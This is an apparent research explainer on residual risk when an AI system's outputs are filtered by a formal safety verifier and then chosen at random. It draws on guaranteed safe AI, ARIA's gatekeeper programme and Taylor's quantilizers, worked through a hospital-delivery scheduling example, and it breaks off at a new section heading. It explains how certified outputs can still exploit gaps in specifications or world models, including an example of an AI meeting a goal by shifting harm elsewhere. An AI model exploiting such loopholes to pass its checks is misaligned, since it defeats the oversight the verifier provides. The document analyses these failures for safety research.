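# Residual risk when sampling at random from a verified safe set

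## Random choice among outputs a verifier has accepted

Several designs for safe AI place a verifier between an AI system and the world. The system proposes an output, such as an action, plan, policy, program or text, and the verifier accepts it only after establishing that it meets a written safety standard. Usually many different outputs would pass, so the designers also need a rule for choosing which one to execute, such as picking at random. A randomly chosen output can still do harm, because the proof of its safety relies on a description of the world and a list of harms, and both can have gaps. The residual risk is the probability that the chosen output does harm through one of those gaps.

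### World model, safety specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of designs and gave it a common structure. In a guaranteed safe AI system, three components produce a quantitative safety guarantee. To illustrate, a firm that delivers supplies to hospitals might use an AI system to draft its delivery schedules.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. The firm's model would contain roads, travel times, vans, the stock at each hospital and the shelf life of refrigerated drugs. It contains probabilities where the firm has good data, as it may for travel times. Without data worth trusting, it contains only a set of possibilities, and the verifier has to check every one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as a set of possibilities, since nobody can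 write a model of people that is both readable and accurate.

The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. For the firm, one clause might cap the probability that any hospital runs out of insulin during the week.

The verifier checks an output against the specification, under the world model, and issues a certificate. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so the firm does not need to trust the AI system that found it.

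In the formal version of the definition, a specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model m. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the policy qualifies if the result V(π, m) falls in a permissible set. All policies that qualify have the same standing under the definition, however different they are in other respects.

### The gatekeeper

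*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds speculative research. The programme aimed to build a system of this kind, which Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. A gatekeeper is an AI system, specific to one application, that works out the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent's behaviour and keeps the agent within agreed limits.

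The gatekeeper has three AI components, each starting from an existing frontier model. The first helps human experts write the world model and the specification, and people then audit both, because everything that follows depends on them. The second searches for proofs of probabilistic bounds, such as a cap on the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The third is a training process that turns a powerful model into a network whose behaviour is easy to verify. If verification of this network fails, a backup policy takes over. It performs worse, but its guarantee holds in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple listed last-mile delivery routing among the possible applications.

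In November 2025 ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme, for which it had set aside £18m. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive without the funding. Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as director and, in the second version of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved the £18m into tools for formal modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and turned the programme towards making society more resilient instead.

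The programme has a total budget of £59m, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. Of that, £22m goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove production software and hardware secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems. One first-round project resembles the delivery firm's case: a team called SAILS interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann's thesis retains the gatekeeper idea as a possible later application, in which a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller share a certificate.

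### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate is a theorem about a specification and a model, and critics of the approach have pressed this point. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes one of them, Andrew Dickson, who gives the example of the Perseverance lander on Mars. The guarantee covered the internal correctness of the onboard software, and nobody had proved anything about the physical landing. The paper concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that no model represents the world perfectly. How much this matters is still disputed, and it depends on where the model differs from the world. An output with a certificate can do harm in three ways.

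The specification may omit the harm. Suppose the firm's specification covers stock, refrigeration and vehicle weight, but not how long a driver may work. A schedule that keeps a driver at the wheel for sixteen hours can then receive a valid certificate. The world model is unlikely to expose the problem either, because Dalrymple and colleagues require it to cover the effects *relevant to the safety specification*. With no clause about drivers, the modellers have no reason to include fatigue. Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications from 0, where there is none, to 7, which encodes everything that humans might want in every context. Only at level 7 could anyone be sure that nothing had been left out, and nobody has written such a specification.

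Specifications can also contain mistakes, since writing one is a kind of programming. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) reports non-trivial errors, some of them several years old, in the specifications of code that had already been verified. One check that helped uncover them looked for conditions that no run of the program reaches. A verifier will report such a condition as satisfied, although it constrains nothing.

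The world model may be wrong. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the underlying hardware, which the proofs took for granted. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) describes a milder case, in which engineers wrote and verified a formal description of a distributed system's protocols, but the running code contained bugs that this verification could not find. The reply to critics proposes sound over-approximation, which means using a model whose claims are loose enough to be true. For example, the firm's model need not predict the exact temperature inside a van if it gives a correct upper limit. This works well when a model is imprecise, but it doesn't help when the modellers have left out a quantity altogether.

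Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proven to satisfy the specification for n steps will do so in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 100, this lower bound is about 90%. The formula assumes that ε is correct for the policy the system executes. If the system chose that policy because its predicted results were excellent, those predictions may come from an error in the model, in which case ε is too low.

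Lastly, the verifier may err. This risk is comparatively small for formal proofs. Ammann describes a database in which every stored theorem is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms", and the checker can be short enough for people to verify by hand. But not every verifier produces a proof. Dalrymple's revised thesis allowed methods whose estimates are guaranteed to become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation. A method of this kind that is stopped early may miss a whole class of failures and accept an output it would have rejected after a longer run.

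Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specification and the assumptions around it as proofs become easier to produce. A run-time monitor can catch some of the remaining errors by comparing incoming data with the world model, and it can hand control to a backup when the two disagree. It works only for quantities that the firm both models and measures, so if fatigue isn't among them, the monitor won't flag an exhausted driver who arrives on time.

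Harm that the guarantee fails to cover, by any of these routes, is *unmodeled harm*. An accepted output that causes it is a *loophole*.

### Choosing among the outputs that pass

More than one output will usually pass verification. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that the pressure to optimize stops once it does. Thousands of schedules might keep every hospital in stock and every drug cold, but the firm can run only one.

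The usual way to choose is by an objective, such as cost. ARIA's original plan leaned toward this approach. Policies had to meet their guarantees and also perform well, and one suggested training method withheld from the learner any action the verifier would reject, so the search for performance stayed inside the verified set. But an objective can omit the same harm as the specification. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. Similarly, the cheapest schedule that passes the firm's verifier may well be cheap because it makes each driver work sixteen hours.

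A random draw does not steer towards such schedules. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good apple without inspecting any. This holds only if rotten apples are rare in the heap the person actually picks from.

That heap has a precise description. The *base distribution*, P, is the probability distribution from which candidate outputs come before any check. If a language model drafts the firm's schedules, P gives the probability of each schedule that the model might draft. The *verified set*, S, contains the outputs that the verifier accepts. The *pass rate*, p = P(S), is the probability that it accepts a single draw from the base distribution. Discarding everything outside S and rescaling what is left, so that the probabilities again add up to one, gives the *restricted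 distribution*:

P(x | S) = P(x) / p for x in S, and 0 for every other x.

A random choice among accepted outputs means a draw from this distribution, so some accepted outputs can be more likely than others. If the language model drafts one acceptable schedule twice as often as another, that schedule is still twice as likely to be chosen after the filter. The simplest way to make the draw is to generate drafts one at a time and execute the first one the verifier accepts.

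A rule can also combine random choice with choice by an objective. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the *quantilizer*, which ranks the outputs of the base distribution by an objective and draws at random from the top fraction q. With q at 1% and a million equally likely drafts, the firm would rank them by cost and pick at random from the cheapest 10,000. At q = 1 the rule imitates the base distribution, as *when to use quantilization* points out. As q shrinks towards zero, it approaches ordinary maximization. Drawing from a verified set works in much the same way, with the verifier's yes or no in place of the ranking and p in place of q. The two rules multiply the probability of each output they keep by 1/q and 1/p respectively, and Taylor's guarantees for quantilizers depend on the increase being no larger than 1/q.

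### A million delivery schedules

Suppose the firm's AI system drafts 1,000,000 schedules for the coming week, all different and all equally likely. About 300,000 of them would cause a harm that the specification covers, such as a hospital running out of insulin or a vaccine getting warm. The verifier accepts 20,000 drafts, so the pass rate is 2%.

The verifier therefore rejects 980,000 drafts, far more than the 300,000 that would do a covered harm. It rejects the other 680,000 because it cannot prove them safe, either because the cautious world model allows for traffic and breakdowns that mostly will not happen, or because the search for a proof runs out of time. If the verifier makes no mistakes and the world model is sound for everything the specification mentions, none of the 300,000 harmful drafts is accepted.

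The specification doesn't mention working hours. Of the million drafts, 2,000 overwork the drivers, and the verifier accepted 40 of those.

| | Accepted | Rejected | All drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwork drivers | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Do not overwork drivers | 19,960 | 978,040 | 998,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 1,960 rejected schedules that overwork drivers failed for reasons unrelated to working hours. Each of the 40 loopholes has a valid certificate, and nothing in the verifier's results distinguishes them from the other 19,960 accepted schedules. The firm draws one of the 20,000 at random and sends out its vans. How likely is that schedule to overwork the drivers, and did the verifier raise or lower that probability compared with a random draw from the unfiltered drafts?

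## How filtering changes the probability of unmodeled harm

For the delivery firm, the verifier neither raised nor lowered the probability of running a schedule that overworks the drivers. Such schedules make up 0.2% of all drafts and 0.2% of the accepted ones. But each of the 40 that passed is fifty times more likely to be run, since its probability has risen from one in a million to one in 20,000. Both results come from dividing by the pass rate, and they are easy to confuse.

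### The loophole share

Let H stand for all the outputs that cause unmodeled harm, whether or not the verifier accepts them. The loopholes are the ones it does accept, so they form the set L = H ∩ S. The *loophole share*, λ, is the probability that a randomly chosen accepted output is a loophole. The restricted distribution gives each accepted output the probability P(x)/p, and adding these up over the loopholes gives

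λ = P(L) / p

The firm's loopholes have a base probability of 40 in a million, or 0.004%. Dividing by a pass rate of 2% gives 0.2%.

In practice the firm would not know P(L), because counting loopholes requires noticing harms that nobody wrote down. It might be able to roughly estimate P(H), perhaps from how often past schedules exhausted the drivers. Every loophole belongs to H, so λ cannot exceed P(H)/p. Here that limit is 0.2% divided by 2%, or 10%.

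Harms also differ in severity. Let c(x) be the unmodeled cost of output x, in any convenient unit, with c(x) = 0 for outputs that do no such harm. The average cost of a random accepted output is

E[c | S] = (1/p) × Σ P(x)c(x), summed over x in S

Extending the sum to the rejected outputs can only increase it, because no cost is negative. The extended sum is E[c], the average cost of a draw from the base distribution. Therefore

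E[c | S] ≤ E[c] / p

The upper limit equals the true average only if every harmful output passes the filter. Suppose each of the 2,000 bad schedules requires 100 hours of driving beyond what is safe. The average over the million drafts is then 0.2 unsafe hours, and dividing by the 2% acceptance rate gives a limit of 10 hours for the average accepted schedule. Only 40 of the 20,000 accepted schedules are bad, so the true average is 0.2 hours.

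The bound depends on costs never being negative. Suppose that, in ways the specification ignores, half of all drafts save hospital staff 1,000 hours of work and the other half add 1,000 hours. The average net cost is zero, so fifty times the average is also zero, but the verifier could still accept drafts only from the bad half. A random accepted schedule would then add 1,000 hours of work. *When to use quantilization* makes the general point that if the part of the outcome the objective omits can be arbitrarily good or bad, a quantilizer keeps a guarantee only by imitating the base distribution exactly.

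The firm can restore the inequality by counting harms without subtracting the benefits that offset them. The baseline harm in the example is then 500 hours and the limit is 25,000 hours, which is valid but too high to be useful. MIRI lists this problem among the weaknesses of quantilizers, which behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Verified risk is not multiplied

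None of this applies to a harm that the specification covers. The firm's clause on insulin caps a risk instead of ruling it out, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise includes systems that meet their specification only with a guaranteed probability. Suppose the cap is 1 in 1,000, and write ε for it. (In the earlier formula for repeated steps, ε was the probability that the model is wrong; here it is a risk that the verifier has certified.)

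The verifier checks the cap for each schedule separately. If r(x) is the probability that schedule x leads to a shortage, then r(x) ≤ ε for every x in S, and so the average is no greater:

Σ P(x | S) r(x) ≤ ε, summed over x in S

The firm's risk of an insulin shortage is therefore at most 1 in 1,000, not 50 in 1,000. This cap holds however the firm chooses among the accepted schedules, even if the choice is made by someone who wants the hospitals to run out. It holds only as far as the world model is right.

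A limit on every member of a group also applies to any subset, but an average over the group may not. If every pupil in a school is under two metres tall, so is every pupil on its basketball team. We can infer much less about the team from the school's average height, because the coach may have picked the tall pupils. For unmodeled harm, the firm has at best an average over the base distribution, and the verifier selects only 2% of that distribution, which may be more harmful than average.

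A verifier's average error rate, even when known, can understate the risk in the drafts it accepts. Suppose the firm's verifier were a statistical test that wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the drafts that do a covered harm. There are 300,000 such drafts, so 300 would get through. If the test still accepts 20,000 drafts in all, 1.5% of those do a harm that the firm believed it had excluded, which is fifteen times the test's error rate. Because the error rate is an average over harmful drafts and doesn't cap the risk of each accepted draft, the harm that gets through counts as unmodeled and the division by p applies to it.

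### One output and one kind of harm

Filtering multiplies the probability of every accepted output by exactly 1/p, whether the schedule is good or bad and whatever the verifier checks for. The total probability of a kind of harm can rise or fall, because some of the outputs that cause it will have failed verification, and their probability has dropped to zero.

The change in frequency of a whole kind of harm compares its rate after filtering, P(H | S), with its rate before, P(H). By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | S) = P(H ∩ S)/p, and P(H ∩ S) = P(S | H) × P(H). Hence

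P(H | S) / P(H) = P(S | H) / p

The numerator on the right is the pass rate among harmful outputs, and the denominator, p, is the pass rate among all outputs. Filtering makes the harm rarer if harmful outputs pass less often than outputs in general, and more common if they pass more often. The ratio ranges from 0, when no harmful output passes, to 1/p, when they all do.

Three versions of the firm's example show the range. They differ only in how many of the 2,000 overworking schedules pass.

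| Overworking schedules accepted | Pass rate among them, P(S \| H) | Change in frequency | Share of accepted schedules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2% | one tenth | 0.02% |
| 40 | 2% | none | 0.2% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 50 times | 10% |

In all three rows, an individual loophole becomes fifty times more likely, but overwork becomes much more common only in the last row. The fifty-fold increase alone is therefore a misleading guide to the change in overwork in the middle row, and even more so in the first.

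Total harm, by contrast, falls in every version, so a firm that counted harmful weeks would see an improvement. Before filtering, about 30% of drafts did some harm, nearly all of it covered by the specification. If filtering eliminates the covered harm, that share drops to 0.2% with 40 loopholes and to 10% with 2,000.

But counting harms gives a warm vaccine and a fatal crash equal weight. Suppose all 2,000 overworking schedules pass, each covered harm has a severity of 1, and each case of overwork has a severity of 100. Filtering then raises the average severity per schedule from 0.3 × 1 + 0.002 × 100 = 0.5 to 0.1 × 100 = 10. At these frequencies, the filter does more harm than good if overwork is at least slightly more than three times as bad as a covered harm. In the version with 40 loopholes, the same severities give an average of 0.2 after filtering.

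The size of 1/p also depends on how good the verifier is at finding proofs. If the firm's verifier could find a proof for each of the 680,000 drafts that fail even though they would do no covered harm, it would accept 700,000 drafts. The factor would then drop from 50 to 1/0.7, or about 1.4, and even if every overworking schedule passed, they would make up only 0.3% of the accepted ones. Most of the fifty-fold increase therefore comes from missing proofs. But when the base distribution seldom produces anything that meets the specification, p stays small however good the verifier becomes.

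Making the specification stricter can raise the loophole share, lower it or leave it unchanged. Stricter rules about harms already on the list can leave an unlisted harm as common as before, or make it more common. Suppose the firm doubles its safety margin for refrigeration and the number of accepted drafts falls from 20,000 to 2,000. If the number of loopholes falls in the same proportion, from 40 to 4, their share remains 0.2%. If all 40 satisfy the new margin, their share rises to 2%. By contrast, a new clause that limits working hours removes the 40 loopholes and almost nothing else, leaving the pass rate at 1.996%.

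### What makes harmful outputs pass more or less often

Everything now turns on whether harmful outputs pass more or less often than the rest, and there are reasons to expect either.

Outputs with unmodeled harm pass the filter more often when an output can meet the specification by shifting a burden onto something nobody measures. For example, a delivery firm with a fixed number of vans may have to reach every hospital before its stock runs out. A schedule can do this with a clever route or with longer driver shifts. Longer shifts also allow more stops, more slack for traffic, and detours to keep deliveries cold, so schedules that use them are easier to prove safe on every requirement the firm wrote. As those requirements get tighter, fewer clever routes meet them, and a larger share of the accepted schedules relies on long hours.

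MIRI's announcement of the quantilizer paper describes an AI system that lowers the cancer rate by raising the rate of some other fatal illness. A specification that mentions only cancer would accept this plan. The announcement adds that a system drawing from a base distribution is less likely to adopt such plans if the distribution gives them low probability. In the formula, P(S | H) may be close to one, but P(H) is tiny, and the loophole share is their product divided by p.

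A comment under *when to use quantilization* gives a human example, in which a school pays a bonus to every teacher whose pupils score above a threshold. A good teacher expects to clear it anyway and teaches normally. A weak teacher's best chance is to drill the pupils for the test, which raises their scores but leaves them knowing less. The threshold gives good teachers no reason to drill, as they might if the bonus kept rising with the score, but the weak teachers who pass will tend to be those who drilled. A reply to the comment adds that a random choice among those who pass works best if the population contains a fixed, finite amount of "counterfeit performance", and that nothing guarantees this once teachers react to the metric. The firm would have the same problem if it retrained its drafting model on the schedules that passed. The ratio P(S | H)/p would still be correct, but retraining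 would change P and therefore the number of schedules that rely on long hours.

Harmful outputs pass less often when the same mistake causes both a fault the verifier can detect and one it can't. A language model that loses track of how many stops it has given a van will produce a route that is too long, so the driver works sixteen hours and the vaccines at the end of the route get warm. The verifier rejects the schedule because of the vaccines, which also removes a case of overwork it could not detect. If most overwork arises this way, very few of the 2,000 schedules pass, and in those that do, overwork is the only serious fault.

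Both mechanisms can operate on the same set of drafts. Suppose that of the 2,000 overworking schedules, 1,800 are careless and 200 satisfy the specification's clauses through long hours. The verifier accepts 4 of the careless schedules and 36 of the others, for a total of 40, as before.

| | Drafts | Accepted | Share of all drafts | Share of accepted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 1,800 | 4 | 0.18% | 0.02% | one ninth |
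| Relying on long hours | 200 | 36 | 0.02% | 0.18% | 9 times |
| All that overwork drivers | 2,000 | 40 | 0.2% | 0.2% | none |

The verifier has replaced one type of overwork with another, but the overall rate hasn't changed, so a firm that tracked only that rate would conclude that the verifier doesn't affect overwork. The remaining type occurs in schedules that look excellent on everything the firm checks, so a human reviewer is probably less likely to catch it. It may also be worse for the drivers, if it means long shifts all week rather than one overlong route.

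For the same reason, "unmodeled harm" has no single ratio. The formula holds for any set of outputs, and the ratio depends on the set. Evidence that a verifier reduces one unlisted harm is weak evidence that it reduces another, unless the two have the same cause.

### Why the restricted distribution is the most cautious choice

The firm could choose among its accepted schedules in other ways, such as always taking the one the language model drafts most often or giving every distinct schedule an equal chance. Some of these rules may do less harm than the restricted distribution, depending on where the loopholes are, but none offers a better guarantee to someone who doesn't know that.

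Let Q be any rule that chooses only from S, and let k be the smallest number for which Q(x) ≤ kP(x) holds for every output x. Then k is the largest factor by which Q raises the probability of any output relative to P. The expected harm under Q is therefore at most k times the expected harm under P, and it reaches this bound when all the harm comes from an output whose probability rises by a factor of k.

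The probabilities under Q add up to one, and they all lie in S. Summing the inequality over S gives

1 = Σ Q(x) ≤ k Σ P(x) = kp

so k ≥ 1/p. No rule that always returns a verified output can have a worst-case factor below 1/p.

Only the restricted distribution attains that minimum. If k = 1/p, then P(x)/p − Q(x) ≥ 0 for every x in S. These differences sum to 1 − 1 = 0 over S, so each must be zero. Hence Q(x) = P(x)/p for every x in S.

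A small example shows what goes wrong with a rule that seems equally fair. Suppose only two schedules pass. The language model drafts schedule A with probability 1.9% and schedule B with probability 0.1%, so the pass rate is again 2%. The restricted distribution chooses A 95% of the time and B 5% of the time, and amplifies each of them fifty-fold. Tossing a coin between them amplifies A by a factor of 26 and B by a factor of 500. If A is the loophole, the coin is the safer rule. If B is the loophole, the coin is ten times as dangerous. A firm that can't tell the two apart, and fears the worse case, should let the base probabilities decide. (In the main example all drafts are equally likely, so the problem doesn't arise.)

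The restricted distribution is also closest to the base distribution by a more common measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL divergence of Q from P is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over outputs drawn from Q. It is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. When Q is the restricted distribution, Q(x)/P(x) equals 1/p for every output Q can return, so the divergence is log(1/p). For the firm, this is log 50, or about 3.9 with natural logarithms.

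To see that nothing on S comes closer, write the ratio Q(x)/P(x) as the product of Q(x)/P(x | S) and 1/p. Taking logarithms and averaging over Q gives

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(· | S)) + log(1/p)

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only when Q is the restricted distribution. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, where they call the restricted distribution "gold" and treat it as the ideal for any language model that must obey a hard constraint. In the example with two schedules, the coin toss has a divergence of about 4.7.

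The Rényi divergences explain why one distribution minimizes both the largest ratio and the average logarithm of the ratio. Members of this family differ in how much weight they place on the largest ratios, and a number called the order identifies each one. KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio, has order 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity. The divergence of order 0 is log(1/P(T)), where T is the set of outputs that Q can return. If Q is confined to S, then P(T) is at most p, so the divergence of order 0 is at least log(1/p). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves that the divergence never decreases as the order rises, so this lower bound applies to every order from zero up. It also shows that conditioning a distribution on a set gives the same divergence at every order, which here is log(1/p). The restricted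 distribution therefore minimizes all of these divergences.

The most important measure for safety is the largest factor by which any output's probability rises. Suppose the firm draws from the restricted distribution 99% of the time and runs one accepted schedule that somebody favours the other 1% of the time. The KL divergence from the base distribution rises only from 3.91 to about 3.96, but the favoured schedule becomes about 10,000 times likelier than under the base distribution, compared with 50 times for a plain random draw. If that schedule is a loophole, the loophole share rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%. A limit on KL divergence allows large increases in the probability of rare outputs, and unmodeled harm may well be rare.

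### Taylor's theorems on quantilizers

Taylor's paper *Quantilizers* (2015) already established most of this for random draws from the top fraction q of a ranking. She proved a limit on how much harm such a draw can cause and showed that, in a certain sense, no other rule does better.

For any harm c(x) that the objective leaves out, provided it is never negative, the expected harm of a quantilizer's choice is at most 1/q times E[c], the expected harm of a draw from the base distribution P. In MIRI's examples, drawing from the top 10% is at most ten times as harmful in expectation as drawing from the base distribution, and drawing from the top 1% is at most a hundred times as harmful. The bound holds because a quantilizer chooses each output x with probability at most P(x)/q, so multiplying by c(x) and summing over all outputs gives at most E[c]/q.

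Suppose a designer requires the expected unlisted cost to stay within 1/q times its base value for every possible cost function, since the cost is assumed to be unknown. Taylor's optimality theorem shows that the quantilizer scores highest on the objective among the rules that meet this requirement.

The demand is equivalent to requiring Q(x) ≤ P(x)/q for every output x. If a rule gave some output x* more probability than P(x*)/q, it would break the limit for some cost function that is zero everywhere except at x*. Under this cap, a rule scores highest by giving the best output as much probability as the cap allows, then the second best, and so on down the ranking until the probabilities add up to one. The outputs it has filled are then exactly the top fraction q.

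If four equally likely schedules would earn the firm 10, 8, 3 and 1, and q is one half, each schedule's probability is capped at 25% divided by one half, or 50%. The best permitted rule gives 50% to each of the top two and earns 9 on average. Always choosing the top schedule would earn 10, but it would quadruple that schedule's probability, and therefore the expected harm from any hidden problem found only in that schedule.

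Sampling at random from a verified set is quantilization with a two-valued objective. Let the objective be 1 for outputs that pass and 0 for outputs that fail, and set q = p. The top fraction p of the base distribution is then the verified set, and the quantilizer samples from it in proportion to P. Taylor's bound becomes E[c]/p, which matches the one derived earlier. The optimality theorem becomes the minimality result. If no output x can have probability above P(x)/p, only the restricted distribution passes verification every time.

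Because so many outputs tie, the effect of choosing another value of q depends on how ties are handled. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines the rule so that outputs tied at the threshold share the available probability in proportion to their base probabilities. If the firm set q at 1%, half its pass rate, all 20,000 accepted schedules would tie for the top place and the result would still be the restricted distribution. The general limit on expected harm would be 100 times the base level, but the actual factor would remain 50. If the firm set q at 4%, the accepted schedules would make up only half of the top 4%, and the other half of the probability would go to schedules that failed verification.

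The two rules therefore differ in what the designer controls. The designer of an ordinary quantilizer chooses q, and can raise it to reduce risk if they accept a worse score. No one can set p directly, because it depends on the specification, the world model, the verifier's capability and the base distribution. A firm that finds a factor of 50 too large has to change one of those.

The system can also decline to act. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor treats the objective as an estimate of what people really want. The estimate is fairly accurate on average over the base distribution, but its errors may fall where they do the most harm. The cautious solution is to quantilize if the result is guaranteed to be better than doing nothing, and otherwise to do nothing. For the firm, which knows only that 0.2% of drafts overwork drivers, the worst case after filtering is a 10% chance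 of overwork. If a week of overwork does eight times as much damage as the week's deliveries do good, the expected damage is 0.8 of the benefit and the firm should send out its vans. If it does twelve times as much, the expected damage exceeds the benefit, and the cautious choice is for the system to return no schedule and a human dispatcher to take over.

All of these limits apply to a single choice, and MIRI's announcement mentions that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If the firm draws a new schedule each week, the expected harm over a year is still at most fifty times its base value, provided that each week's harm depends only on that week's schedule. But some harms depend on a combination of schedules. For example, drivers might recover from one exhausting week but break down after two in a row. Under the base distribution, the chance that two successive schedules both overwork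 them is 0.2% × 0.2%, or one in 250,000. If every overworking schedule passes verification, filtering raises that chance to 10% × 10%, or one in 100, which is 2,500 times as high. The worst-case factor for a harm that needs n particular choices is (1/p)ⁿ.

Taylor's limit and the inequality for verified sets both take the expected cost under the base distribution as given. *Embedded Agency* lists how to estimate it among the questions that quantilization leaves open. Both results depend heavily on this number. The firm's worst case is 10% because 0.2% of its drafts overwork the drivers and 2% pass the verifier. If 2% overworked the drivers, the worst case would be 100%, and every schedule the firm could run might overwork them.

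## Which base distributions give loopholes little probability

A firm that wants few loopholes among its accepted schedules needs a base distribution whose probability of producing a loophole, P(L), is small compared with the pass rate, p, because the loophole share is P(L)/p. Even a tiny P(L) can give a large loophole share if p is also tiny. Suppose the delivery firm runs the same verifier on drafts from three sources. The middle row is its usual case.

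| Source of drafts | Pass rate, p | Loopholes among all drafts, P(L) | Loophole share, λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on human dispatchers' schedules | 1% | 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| General language model | 2% | 40 in a million | 0.2% |
| All possible timetables, equally likely | 1 in a billion | 1 in 2 billion | 50% |

The random timetables are by far the most dangerous source, even though they contain the fewest loopholes per draft. Almost none of them pass, and half of those that do keep the hospitals supplied by making drivers work sixteen hours.

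The pass rate is P(L) plus the probability of an honest pass, meaning an accepted output that does no unmodeled harm. The loophole share λ therefore depends only on the ratio of these two probabilities. If a draw is 999 times as likely to pass honestly as through a loophole, λ is 0.1%, whether honest passes make up half of all draws or one in a billion. A base distribution can thus lower λ by making honest passes more likely, as well as by making loopholes less likely.

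### Narrow and broad loopholes

Some loopholes work only if many details are exactly right. Suppose a schedule contains 40 pairs of neighbouring stops that a van could visit in either order, and one combination of orders, out of about 1.1 trillion, triggers a fault in the vans' navigation software. If the base distribution makes both orders equally likely for each pair, independently of the others, that combination has probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Filtering multiplies this by 50, to about 5 in 100 billion.

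A loophole that needs k specific bits generally has a base probability near 2⁻ᵏ. A filter with a 2% pass rate removes about 5.6 of the 40 bits of protection, leaving more than 34. A pass rate of one in a trillion would remove nearly all of them.

The calculation counts the forty details as forty bits, which assumes that the base distribution makes every combination of them equally likely. If it instead puts each pair in the harmful order 90% of the time, perhaps because a language model learned that tendency in training, the harmful combination appears in 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, of drafts, and filtering could raise that to 74%.

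Narrow loopholes also add up. It would take about 220 million separate forty-bit loopholes to bring the firm's loophole share to 1%, and about a billion to bring it to 5%. A single condition can produce a billion of them. If only 10 of the 40 details matter, the other 30 can take any values, which gives about a billion combinations.

A loophole is broad when it depends on few details of the output. For example, a schedule overworks the drivers whenever their shifts are too long, which can happen in countless ways. Among the firm's drafts this has a probability of 0.2%, or about 2⁻⁹, so random sampling starts with nine bits of protection against overwork, compared with forty against the navigation fault. Random sampling protects much better against bugs in a verifier's code than against omissions, such as a clause missing from the specification or a quantity missing from the world model. Omissions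 are the usual source of broad loopholes, while bugs are more often narrow because they tend to need an unusual input.

### Human demonstrations, language models and all possible plans

The best reason to expect few broad loopholes is that the people who produced the outputs cared about things nobody wrote down. The firm's dispatchers have never read a clause about working hours, but they avoid sixteen-hour shifts because exhausted drivers complain, resign or crash. Their past schedules reflect that knowledge and much else that the firm would never think to specify. They also reflect bad habits, so if the dispatchers overworked drivers every December, a model trained on their schedules will probably generate schedules that do the same.

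Last year's schedules won't fit next week's orders, so the firm needs a model that imitates the dispatchers. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a general version of this, which is to train a generative model on human-written text and prompt it to describe how a good person would accomplish the task. The prompt also fits a person who wrongly believes they are good, so some draws will imitate such a person instead. According to the post, the method would be about as safe as a human and not much more powerful. A single draw is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry, because both are rare in the base distribution.

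A commenter on the post is much less worried about the purely statistical risk from filtering than about the risk that the training distribution was never safe. This seems right at a pass rate of 2%. The firm can calculate the fifty-fold factor exactly, but it can't easily tell whether its dispatchers' records contain ten times as much overwork as it believes, which could make the loophole share ten times as high.

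A general language model learns from a vast number of authors, including good dispatchers, careless ones, novelists and other AI systems. It gives a weaker form of the same reason for confidence, because most people who write about shifts assume that drivers sleep. It can also draft schedules for situations the firm's own dispatchers have never met. But the firm doesn't know whose schedules the model is imitating, which can change with the prompt. Developers also usually train such a model further on human ratings, and its outputs may then no longer predict what people would write. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, analyse language models as predictors and are unsure how well that description fits models trained this way.

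A uniform distribution over all possible plans contains no human knowledge. In a random timetable, a driver gets a rest break only by chance. A common refinement weights plans by simplicity, so that each extra bit of description halves a plan's probability. This works well against narrow loopholes, since a plan that needs 40 extra bits to exploit a fault gets only 2⁻⁴⁰ of the weight of the plain version. But it may make broad loopholes more likely. Rest breaks take space to describe, and if leaving them out saves five bits, a schedule without breaks becomes 32 times as likely as the same schedule with them.

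### Staying close to the filtered outcomes

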